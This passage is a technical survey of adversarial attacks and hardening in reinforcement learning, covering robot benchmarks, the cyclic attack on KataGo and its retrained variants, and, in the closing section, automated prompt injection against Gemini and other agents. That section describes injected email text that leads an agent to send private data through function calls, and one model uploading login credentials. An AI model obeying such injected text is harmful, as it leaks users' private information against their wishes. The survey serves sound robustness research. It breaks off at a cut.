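A fixed attack budget can be too large in one state and too small in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can recover from a badly distorted observation because most nearby positions lead to similar outcomes. On the bridge, the same distortion sends it over the edge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent never gets across during training and can't learn to do better. But with a budget small enough for the bridge, the agent learns little anywhere else.

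They therefore limit the damage an attack may do, and let the strength follow from that. Let $Q_\xi(s,a)$ be the most that an agent adapted to attack $\xi$ could still earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the same quantity without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the same under the most damaging attack in the full budget. An attack is allowed if

$$Q_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

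If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 means that the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 68. $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Under the strongest allowed attack, an action is worth roughly $(1-\alpha)Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha Q_{\text{clean}}$. The agent should therefore take a safer route if the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in clean reward, which is 1.5 times for an $\alpha$ of 0.6.

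Nobody can compute these values exactly for a simulated robot, so the training program estimates them at every step:

1. A slowly updated copy of the agent stands in for the perfectly adapted one. A network called the critic estimates what this copy would earn if the attack had strength $\eta$ now and obeyed the rule afterwards. Another network estimates the copy's returns with no attack and with a constant full-strength attack, which together give the threshold.
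2. The program checks 40 possible strengths and finds the largest one, $\eta^*$, at which the critic's estimate still meets the threshold.
3. It draws the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that falls below $\eta^*$ 99% of the time.
4. It shifts the observation by that amount in the direction that most lowers the estimated value of the agent's action.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that had already learned to run. Agents trained at one constant strength did well against attacks of that strength but much worse against considerably weaker or stronger ones. So hardening can fail to transfer to another budget even when the attacker's aim and method stay the same. Drawing the strength uniformly at random during training gave robustness over a wider range. The agent trained with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 earned more reward than these agents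 at every strength tested, and also without an attack. In tests with two other simple attacks, agents trained for one condition sometimes did slightly better in that condition.

It is less clear that adapting to the state produced the gain. HalfCheetah runs on flat, open ground with nothing like a bridge, and each setting had only three training runs. The exponential draw also matters because its average is only a little over a fifth of $\eta^*$, so the agent faces mostly mild attacks and a few strong ones, whereas a uniform draw averages half its maximum. A comparison with exponential draws that ignore the state would show how much the critic adds. The test attacks were also simple, using a single gradient step or a random direction, and none was learned.

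### A population of attackers

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) train an agent against several attackers in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They describe a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from one side, the robot learns to push against it, and may fall when the wind stops or turns. With several attackers, a robot that learns to cancel one wind is vulnerable to another attacker, so it has to learn a gait that works in both winds.

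Hardening the agent on a line against an upward pull exposed it to a downward one, so it would benefit in the same way from training against both attackers. If each attacker has a budget of 0.1, this training would favour a threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, where neither can move the agent out of the rewarded band.

RAP trains the agent against several attackers that start with different random weights. Before each episode, the program picks one attacker at random. That attacker adds up to 0.25 to each of the agent's motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, but does not alter the robot's observations. PPO updates the agent from all episodes and each attacker only from the episodes it took part in, with $-r$ as the attacker's reward. The training loss does not force the attackers to differ.

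Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents on unfamiliar attackers by swapping attackers between separate training runs. An agent trained with one attacker earned a high reward against it but did very badly against the attacker from any other run. Agents trained with three attackers were generally robust to the swap. The researchers acknowledge that attackers trained as a group might be weaker, since each gets less training. They therefore also measured reward on eight new combinations of friction for each robot. In the table, "varied physics" means training with random friction and mass and no attacker.

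| Robot | No attacker | One | Three | Five | Varied physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

On Ant, training against a population of attackers was hardly better than training against one. On Hopper, the population gave a much higher average, but the gain was uneven. With three attackers, Hopper earned over 2,000 on five of the eight friction settings but only about 600 on the other three, where a single attacker had given about 500. Varied physics gave around 1,600 to 1,700 on all eight. Adding attackers beyond three didn't help Hopper, possibly because total training stayed the same, so each attacker got a smaller share.

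All attackers in the population have the same objective, which is to lower the agent's reward, so the population adds variety only in how they do this.

### Several policies and a choice between them

A single policy hardened against every attack may be too cautious when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROTECTED, a method that prepares a small set of policies and lets the agent choose between them after deployment.

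A policy is not worth keeping if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Such a policy is dominated, and training tries to find ones that aren't. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the reward of policy $\pi$ under attacker $\nu$. Given policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, the program trains the next policy together with an attacker to increase

$$J(\pi,\nu)-\max_{i\le k}J(\pi_i,\nu).$$

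The attacker looks for an attack that the new policy withstands and the old ones don't, whereas in alternating training it would look only for the lowest reward. The program updates the attacker with SA-RL or PA-AD and the policy with PPO, then adds the finished policy to the set and starts again.

During deployment, the agent uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing between options whose payoffs may change. All policies start with equal weight. Before each episode, the agent draws policy $\pi$ with probability $\omega_t(\pi)$, and afterwards it updates the weights from the reward $R_t$:

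$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i\le t}\hat R_i(\pi)\Big),\qquad \hat R_i(\pi)=\begin{cases}R_i/\omega_i(\pi)&\text{if }\pi\text{ acted in episode }i,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$\beta$ sets how fast the weights change. Dividing by $\omega_i(\pi)$ compensates for how seldom the agent tries policies with a low weight. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy in the set is at most $2H\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$ after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $K$ policies. With five policies and 800 episodes, this bound is a fifth of the highest possible reward. In the experiments, the agent reliably identified its best policy within about 800 episodes.

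The table compares PROTECTED, using a set of five policies, with WocaR, the strongest of the earlier methods tested. Each cell gives PROTECTED's reward, then WocaR's.

| Robot | Clean | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 / 3,616 | 3,332 / 3,277 | 2,526 / 2,390 | 2,896 / 2,579 |
| Walker | 6,319 / 4,156 | 5,916 / 4,093 | 6,085 / 3,770 | 5,803 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 / 6,032 | 5,457 / 5,319 | 5,089 / 5,365 | 4,411 / 4,269 |
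| Ant | 5,769 / 5,596 | 4,683 / 4,339 | 4,524 / 3,822 | 4,312 / 3,164 |

PROTECTED trains with attackers of the SA-RL or PA-AD type, so RS is the better test of whether its robustness transfers to a new attack method. Under RS, it leads by only 2% on Hopper, 3% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Ant. Its lead is larger on Walker, but its agent there also earns 52% more without any attack, so part of that lead comes from walking better. On Ant, PROTECTED also did better than WocaR and PA-ATLA when a PA-AD attacker switched on and off between episodes.

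Three policies did nearly as well as seven, although Liu and colleagues proved that some tasks need exponentially many policies. Training took about twice as long as with WocaR or PA-ATLA.

Relying on observed reward would be a problem against a targeted attacker. If the attacker steers the agent without lowering its reward, nothing prompts a change of policy. An attacker who needs a single accident can also cause it long before episode 800. Under the maximum-reward attack from the safety experiments, EXP3 could even make the agent less safe, because it would tend to settle on whichever policy is easiest to push over the speed limit.

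### Teams facing an attacker of unknown type

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, come closest to varying the attacker's aim. They train teams of agents in which an attacker may take control of one member's actions. The other members don't know which one the attacker controls or what the attacker wants.

Since nobody can list every possible aim, their method, BATPAL, sorts attackers by how much they hurt an ordinary team. Let $V_{\max}$ be that team's reward without an attack, $V_{\min}$ its reward when the captured member does its worst, and $V$ its reward under the attacker in question. The attacker's severity is

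$$\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst case. The experiments divide this range into four equal bands, and training proceeds as follows:

1. For each band, an attacker learns to do as much damage as possible to the team in training, while its severity against the ordinary team stays within the band.
2. The team trains at the same time, sometimes with one of these attackers in its ranks and sometimes without.
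3. Each agent has a recurrent network that estimates from past observations which member is compromised and how severe the attack is. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an input.

The bands keep the attackers different from one another. Members of a RAP population can turn into copies of the most destructive attacker, but an attacker restricted to mild damage can't.

The tests used two StarCraft battles, a foraging game, and a game in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. Three attackers were new to every method. One minimises the team's reward, and the other two also try to behave like a normal teammate. The table averages each team's results over these three. Scores are win rates in StarCraft and rewards scaled from 0 to 1 in the other two games. The last column is for a team that knows the attacker and has trained against it.

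| Task | Ordinary team | RAP | Better of two other methods | BATPAL | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Landmarks | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

BATPAL beat RAP in 11 of the 12 comparisons and lost almost no performance when there was no attack. On the first two tasks, RAP did worse than an ordinary team under attack, and without an attack it scored 0.71 and 0.57, against 0.97 and 0.99 for the ordinary team. Training against a population of attackers can therefore make agents perform worse both with and without an attack.

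Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four fixed attackers that struck different balances between doing damage and looking normal. In the smaller StarCraft battle, this team won 14% of games against a new attacker of the same general kind, compared with 52% for BATPAL. They conclude that variety alone is not enough. But BATPAL's attackers keep learning during training and these four did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how BATPAL chooses its attackers.

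The estimate of the attacker's type matters too. Without it, BATPAL's win rate against the reward-minimising attacker in that battle fell from 72% to 33%. Giving the agents the true type instead of an estimate produced about the same result, 34%. The researchers attribute this to the type describing only how severe an attack is, since a new attacker of the same severity may behave quite differently.

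BATPAL's attackers differ in how much harm they do and, in the tests, in how normal they try to look. None of them tries to cause a particular behaviour. An attacker that made a team behave in a chosen way without reducing the team's reward would have a severity of zero, and BATPAL would class it as harmless.

### When the defence does more damage than the attack

RAP's low scores without an attack are a mild case of a wider problem. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a benchmark of 192 combinations of six agents, four attack conditions and eight defence conditions. The agents land a spacecraft in LunarLander or drive on a simulated highway. The defences are filters applied to each observation before the agent receives it. The benchmark includes no adversarial training, so it can't show whether training against varied attackers helps, but it does show how much a defence can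 lower an agent's scores when there is no attack.

The table gives reward averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, as a fraction of clean reward. Observation averaging replaces each observation with the mean of the last three. Clipping limits readings that look like outliers, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with an earlier one.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging | Clipping | Detector |
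|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, one gradient step | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC, ten gradient steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, SAC, ten gradient steps | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On LunarLander, clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. The DQN agent's score with the detector was almost identical under all three attacks, which suggests that the detector itself caused the loss. Averaging nearly halved the reward of a highway agent that the attacks had not hurt, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. The attacks were not adapted to the filters, so an adaptive attacker could probably do more damage.

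One highway agent, trained with PPO, scored 1.000 under every attack and every defence in the published results. An agent that ignores its observations and always takes the same action would score the same. The differences between the two tasks are also a reason to be cautious about reward-preserving attacks, which have been tested on only one.

### Adversarial data without a pessimistic target

Adversarial training usually changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced any robustness. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* examines the parts of one method that combines three changes. The agent collects data under attack. It calculates its learning target, the value that each update moves towards, by assuming the worst about the true state. When it acts, it picks the action with the best worst-case value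 across all states consistent with what it has seen.

The researchers' own variant, PB-GT, keeps the adversarial data but returns to the ordinary learning target and picks the action with the highest value for the observed state. They also tested each trained agent with the other rule for choosing actions. The main test is a five-by-five grid with a prize and a bomb, where the attacker can show the agent a neighbouring cell. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The table gives average rewards over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's lowest result across tests with 21 learned attackers and with no attack.

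| Training | Rule for acting | Clean | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Adversarial data, ordinary target (PB-GT) | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Adversarial data, ordinary target | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Adversarial data, worst-case target | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Adversarial data, worst-case target | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |

Adversarial data with the ordinary target and rule improved the worst result by only 19 points. Most of the protection came from the worst-case rule for acting, but this rule also hurt performance. With no attacker present, the agent still treated three or four cells as possible, and it avoided the bomb so cautiously that about 70% of episodes ran to the step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs of the full method, the agent performed worst when nobody attacked it.

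On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, PB-GT did worse than standard Q-learning. PB-GT's average reward was 418 without an attack and 131 under random noise, while standard Q-learning's was 500 and 291. When the researchers applied the worst-case rule to the standard agent, which had never trained under attack, it earned the full 500 in both conditions. In their main CartPole test, the rule made each decision take about 34 times as long.

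This is largely because PB-GT uses the true state and the true next state in each update. The attacker therefore affects only which states the agent visits. If the agent visits every state often enough and the discount factor is below 1, the tabular form of the method learns the same values as it would without an attacker, so those values contain no information about false observations.

The result therefore doesn't extend to all adversarial training. In ATLA and in training with reward-preserving attacks, the policy itself learns to act on altered observations, and ATLA did worse when its updates used the true states. More varied attackers would probably not help PB-GT much either, because its updates would still leave out the altered observations those attackers produce.

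## Hardened agents facing newly trained attackers

Many attackers in the earlier tests trained directly against the hardened agent. But those tests seldom included the attacker used for hardening, so they don't show how much difference training a new attacker makes. In the experiments below, researchers hardened an agent, tested it against the attacker it had met in training, and then trained a new attacker against it. Some simulated robots withstood the new attackers, but the Go program KataGo, which used far more computing power, did not.

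### Pushing a robot towards another goal

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack the victim's actions instead of its observations. The victim is a simulated robot that has learned to drive to a goal. At each step it chooses motor commands $a_t$ between −1 and 1, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_t$, and the robot carries out $a_t+\delta_t$. The attacker wants the robot to arrive at a different goal. If $d_t$ is the robot's distance from that goal, the attacker earns

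$$\hat r_t=\begin{cases}d_{t-1}-d_t-I_t&\text{if }d_t>0,\\1&\text{if }d_t=0,\end{cases}$$

where $I_t$ is 1 when the robot is at its own goal and 0 otherwise. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Lee and colleagues trained victim and attacker with PPO for 5 million steps each.

The victim still sees its true position, so it can correct its course at the next step, but the attack often worked anyway. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a new pair of goals appears whenever the robot reaches either one. On the easier of two robots, the victim reached 11.1 of the attacker's goals per episode and 0.8 of its own. On a two-wheeled car, it reached 5.5 of the attacker's goals and 4.7 of its own.

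Those attackers saw only the victim's actions and information about their own goal. Attackers that also saw the victim's observations reached just 6.2 and 1.5 goals. An attacker can ignore inputs it doesn't need, so the extra inputs must have made training harder. A tester who gave the attacker all of this information would have badly underestimated the victim's weakness.

Lee and colleagues tried to harden the victims in several ways. Training the victim and the attacker together from scratch failed, and so did training a new victim from scratch against a finished attacker. It did help to take a victim that could already drive and train it further against a finished attacker. On average, across five victims that had been easy to steer, this lowered the attacker's goals per episode from 10.8 to 6.0 and raised the victim's own goals under attack from 1.0 to 5.7. Without an attack, the victim's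 goals fell from 11.5 to 9.4.

Only three of the five victims became robust. If the other two still reached about 10.8 of the attacker's goals, the three must have reached only about 3. Lee and colleagues then trained new attackers against all five victims. The new attackers learned little against the three robust victims but succeeded against the other two.

Their explanation is that robust victims use extreme actions. Among 20 cars trained from different random starting weights, those that most often gave commands of exactly −1 or 1 were the hardest to steer. Adversarial training made the three victims that became robust give far more of these commands. A victim that corrects its course at full power can presumably cancel more of any attacker's push. The attacker's goals were also random, so the victims couldn't simply learn to avoid one destination.

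This robustness may not extend to altered observations. Lee and colleagues note that smooth policies tend to resist such alterations better, but their hardened robots switch abruptly between extremes, much like the easily misled agent on a line. Constant switching also wears out real motors.

The evidence for transfer is also limited. It comes from only three victims, and the new attackers used the same learning algorithm as the old ones. Many attackers had failed to learn even against ordinary cars, so a new attacker's failure could be due to the training method as well as the victim.

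### Opponents that only want to win

In a game, an attacker can be the opponent. The attackers below try to win rather than copy a behaviour chosen in advance. Since one player's win is the other's loss, these attackers are reward-minimising.

They are still relevant to transfer because they isolate the effect of retraining. The new attacker has the same aim as the old one, follows the same rules and usually learns with the same algorithm. If it beats a victim that the old one couldn't, a change of aim can't explain its success. A designer whose hardening fails this test has little reason to trust it against retrained attackers with different aims.

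In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoids that had learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). In one game, the attacker was supposed to stop the victim from getting past. It learned instead to fall over and curl up on the ground, which destabilised the victim. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) report that the attackers needed only 3% as many training steps as the victims.

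They also describe how the earlier team trained a victim further against a finished attacker. The victim became robust to that attacker, but repeating the attack produced another that beat it. The hardened victim also did worse against normal opponents. A different group later found that training against a strong attack also protected victims from weaker ones, but never trained an attacker against the hardened victims.

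### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) described the win as an unexpected success.

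In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or gradients. When searching for a move, the attacker used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million visits. The attacker isn't otherwise good at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

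Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to favour defence because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and better defence should not conflict with better play. They tested KataGo's own hardened networks, built a hardened version themselves, and trained a program with a different architecture.

The table gives the attacker's win rate at different amounts of search by the victim. The attacker always uses 600 visits. Its training compute is measured in days on one V100 graphics processor and includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from. The last column compares this with the victim's training compute.

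| Victim | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 | 65,536 | GPU-days | Share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 4,476 | 13% |
| | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
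| Nine rounds of hardening | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| | "Atari" | 81% | 4% | – | 1,401 | 5% |
| | "Stall" | 91% | 5% | – | 2,434 | 9% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | 2.5% | – | – | 2,223 | 393% |
| | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

### Adding positions from the attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training against the new network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

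Newly trained attackers beat KataGo twice more. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. In February 2024 Wu added positions from that attacker's games to KataGo's training, and by May the attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%. A tester with only the existing attackers would have thought the problem nearly solved. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, using less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. The resulting attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

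This attacker also did better against the older December network at 65,536 visits than the attacker trained specifically against it (35% versus 27%), so the first test of the December network had understated its weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier attacker had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It sets up a position where KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones in a sequence that relies on capturing one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. The hardening probably didn't create the weakness, because Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

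Training KataGo on positions from this attack reduced the attack's win rate from 91% to zero in 200 games. KataGo can therefore learn to counter a known attack very well, but the next cyclic attacker still beat it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran more intensive adversarial training, alternating between training the victim and training the attacker, as ATLA does. They started from the June 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained until it won most games at a chosen amount of search or reached its compute limit.

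In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating the older attackers, whose games were still in its training data. But after nine rounds, the last attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The victim had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original network with equal search.

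The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly, probably because they had got stuck in training. The ninth attacker could also beat the victims from those rounds, even at 4,096 visits. If the researchers had stopped after round 8, their victim would have looked robust mainly because its attacker was bad.

Two other attackers were trained without the intermediate victims. The "atari" attacker started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, which Go players call atari, while the ring forms. The "stall" attacker spends its first few moves passing. Both beat the hardened victim at 512 visits, but rarely at 4,096.

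Humans can counter all these cyclic attacks in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues write that a person who can beat one attack can almost certainly beat them all, whereas the victims had to learn each variant separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the experiments, KataGo's developer also doubts that the differences between variants matter much. On this view, nine rounds of training taught the victim to handle many examples of the weakness but did not remove it.

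More rounds might eventually cover enough examples, but training attackers takes a lot of computing. Over the nine rounds, it took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed to train the victims. The victims quickly learned to defend against an attack once they had it to train on.

### A different network

Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, the developer suggested that such a network learns a simple local rule for counting a group's empty neighbours. The rule works in nearly every game but fails on large rings, which are rare in training. The developer was more than 70% confident that this was the main cause.

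Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than KataGo, but with 32,768 visits it reached about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the transformer. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78%, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits of search. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness, though a larger transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn how to handle rings.

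Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combine convolutional and transformer layers in one network. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

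That is a real improvement in reading these positions, but Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker. The transformer had looked far more robust than this until Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against it. No published Go defence appears to have held against an attacker trained against it.

In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". The outlet 三言财经 reports in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that Ke described making chaotic moves that the program passively follows until it collapses, and said that people could win this way even after giving the program nine stones. Ke didn't name a current version of any program, so his remark doesn't show how well the newest KataGo resists such play.

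All these attackers trained against a fixed victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might instead keep updating the victim while an attacker tries to learn its weaknesses. The attacker's environment would then keep changing, and what it had learned could go out of date.

### What it costs to train an attacker

If every hardened agent eventually loses to some attacker, a tester can still ask how much work that attacker took. Tseng and colleagues define this as training-compute robustness. For a victim $\pi$ and a chosen win rate $w$, it is

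$$C_w(\pi)=\min_\nu\big\{c(\nu):\ \nu\text{ beats }\pi\text{ in at least a share }w\text{ of games}\big\},$$

where $c(\nu)$ is the computing needed to train attacker $\nu$, and the attacker may use no more computing per move than the victim. Nobody can search through every way of training an attacker, so an experiment gives only an upper limit.

To reach a 50% win rate, an attacker never needs more training than the victim received, because a copy of the victim wins half the games. An attacker who can obtain the victim's weights can copy them and needs no training. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, so for KataGo, measuring how much training an attacker needs is informative only for higher win rates or for attackers who choose not to use the weights.

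Czempin and Gleave used a similar measure to test training against a population of opponents. In their Laser Tag game, two players try to hit each other with a beam of light. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to attackers trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat agents trained against 80 opponents.

Each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent, so the defence took about 2 billion extra training steps but added less than 15 million to the attacker's training. In the researchers' other game, Simple Push, two opponents worked as well as sixteen. The attack on self-play agents in that game had succeeded only after the researchers added a channel for messages that a sensible player would ignore.

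Agents can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by attackers' success rate or by how much training attackers need to beat them. Czempin and Gleave continued training the Laser Tag attackers for 50 million steps. Attackers facing self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, while those facing population-trained agents went on to win. The final results would therefore favour self-play as a defence, but the number of steps to the first success is more relevant here because a real attacker would stop training once it was winning. The averages are noisy, since some self-play agents were naturally hard to beat.

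Czempin and Gleave argue that making attacks require more resources is useful even if a determined attacker can still succeed. A company can limit how often outsiders query its agent, and many attackers have little computing power. The argument is weaker for KataGo because anyone can run it at home as often as they like.

It also assumes that each attacker has to supply all the training compute. The original cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days to find, but a skilled player can now copy it by hand. The retrained attacker against the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days if one counts all its predecessors, but someone who already had the May 2023 attacker needed only 293. Training compute therefore measures how hard an attack is to discover, but it can be a very poor measure of how hard the attack is to use afterwards.

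Comparing the attacker's training with the victim's can also mislead, because a victim that needed little training can look exceptionally robust. In the table, the transformer's attacker needed 467% as much training as the transformer, mainly because the transformer itself needed so little. The extra training that adapted the original attacker to the transformer was less than the transformer's own training.

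A tester also cannot safely extrapolate from an attack that has stalled. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search. The "atari" attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. More training might or might not have produced a similar jump. The ninth-round attacker won 59% of games against the same victim, so better attacks existed.

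The most informative result is therefore the attacker's success rate at each stage of its training, against victims with different amounts of search. At 256 visits, the "atari" attacker won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker learned to beat the unhardened network. At 4,096 visits, it never came close to the original's 97%. Nine rounds of hardening did not increase the compute needed to beat KataGo when it searched little, but increased it considerably when KataGo searched a lot.

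## Browser agents trained against automated prompt injection

Developers of language-model agents run the same loop of attack and retraining as the Go researchers, but on products that open web pages, read email, search files and send messages for users. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text in a page, email or file to make the agent that reads it do something its user didn't ask for, such as forwarding private documents. Training has made agents much more resistant to known injections, but much of that resistance disappeared in the few published tests where testers adapted an attack to a hardened model.

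### A targeted attack made of text

A language model receives the user's request and any text it retrieves as one long input, and it doesn't reliably separate instructions it should obey from material it should only read. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write the attacker's problem as

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb E_{u,d}\big[\mathcal A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big].$$

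Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is private information in the conversation, $x$ is the injected text and $M$ is the model's output. The score $\mathcal A$ is 1 if the output includes a particular function call that contains the private information, and 0 otherwise. A function call is a structured command that other software carries out, such as a command to send an email.

Prompt injection is a targeted behaviour attack because the attacker chooses the action in advance and leaves the victim's network unchanged. The victim may still complete its own task, so a test that scores only that task can miss the attack. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) show an older OpenAI model that correctly answered a question about a company's accounts but also uploaded the user's login credentials.

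An attacker usually writes a prompt injection once, without knowing the private information or exactly what the user will ask, so the text has to work in many different conversations. The attackers on robot arms, by contrast, saw the true state at every step and chose a false one to suit it.

The attacker also has no small budget $\epsilon$. Wallace and colleagues limit where the attacker may write, typically to one search result, email or file, and reject text that breaks rules on format or length, but the attacker can otherwise write almost anything. Policy smoothing, which worked best against imitation attacks on robot arms, therefore has no obvious counterpart here. An agent that summarises emails has to respond to what they contain, and a harmful email may differ from a harmless one by a single sentence. Developers instead train the agent on examples of attacks, so the source of those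 examples matters a great deal.

### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In Google DeepMind's published tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if Gemini emails the attacker the user's private information, such as a passport number, or writes it into a calendar event that the attacker can read. Shi and colleagues optimised each injection on invented conversations and tested it on 500 others.

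A score of 0 or 1 gives an attacker little to learn from while every attempt fails. The three main attack methods therefore use finer scores:

- Actor-Critic has one language model propose injections and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that the victim will make the desired call.
- Beam Search starts from a plain request, adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise the same probability.
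- TAP, short for tree of attacks with pruning, sees only the victim's output. It prefers injections whose output needs the fewest edits to become the desired call.

Against a Gemini 2.0 model without defences, at least one of these methods succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

Google DeepMind then used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

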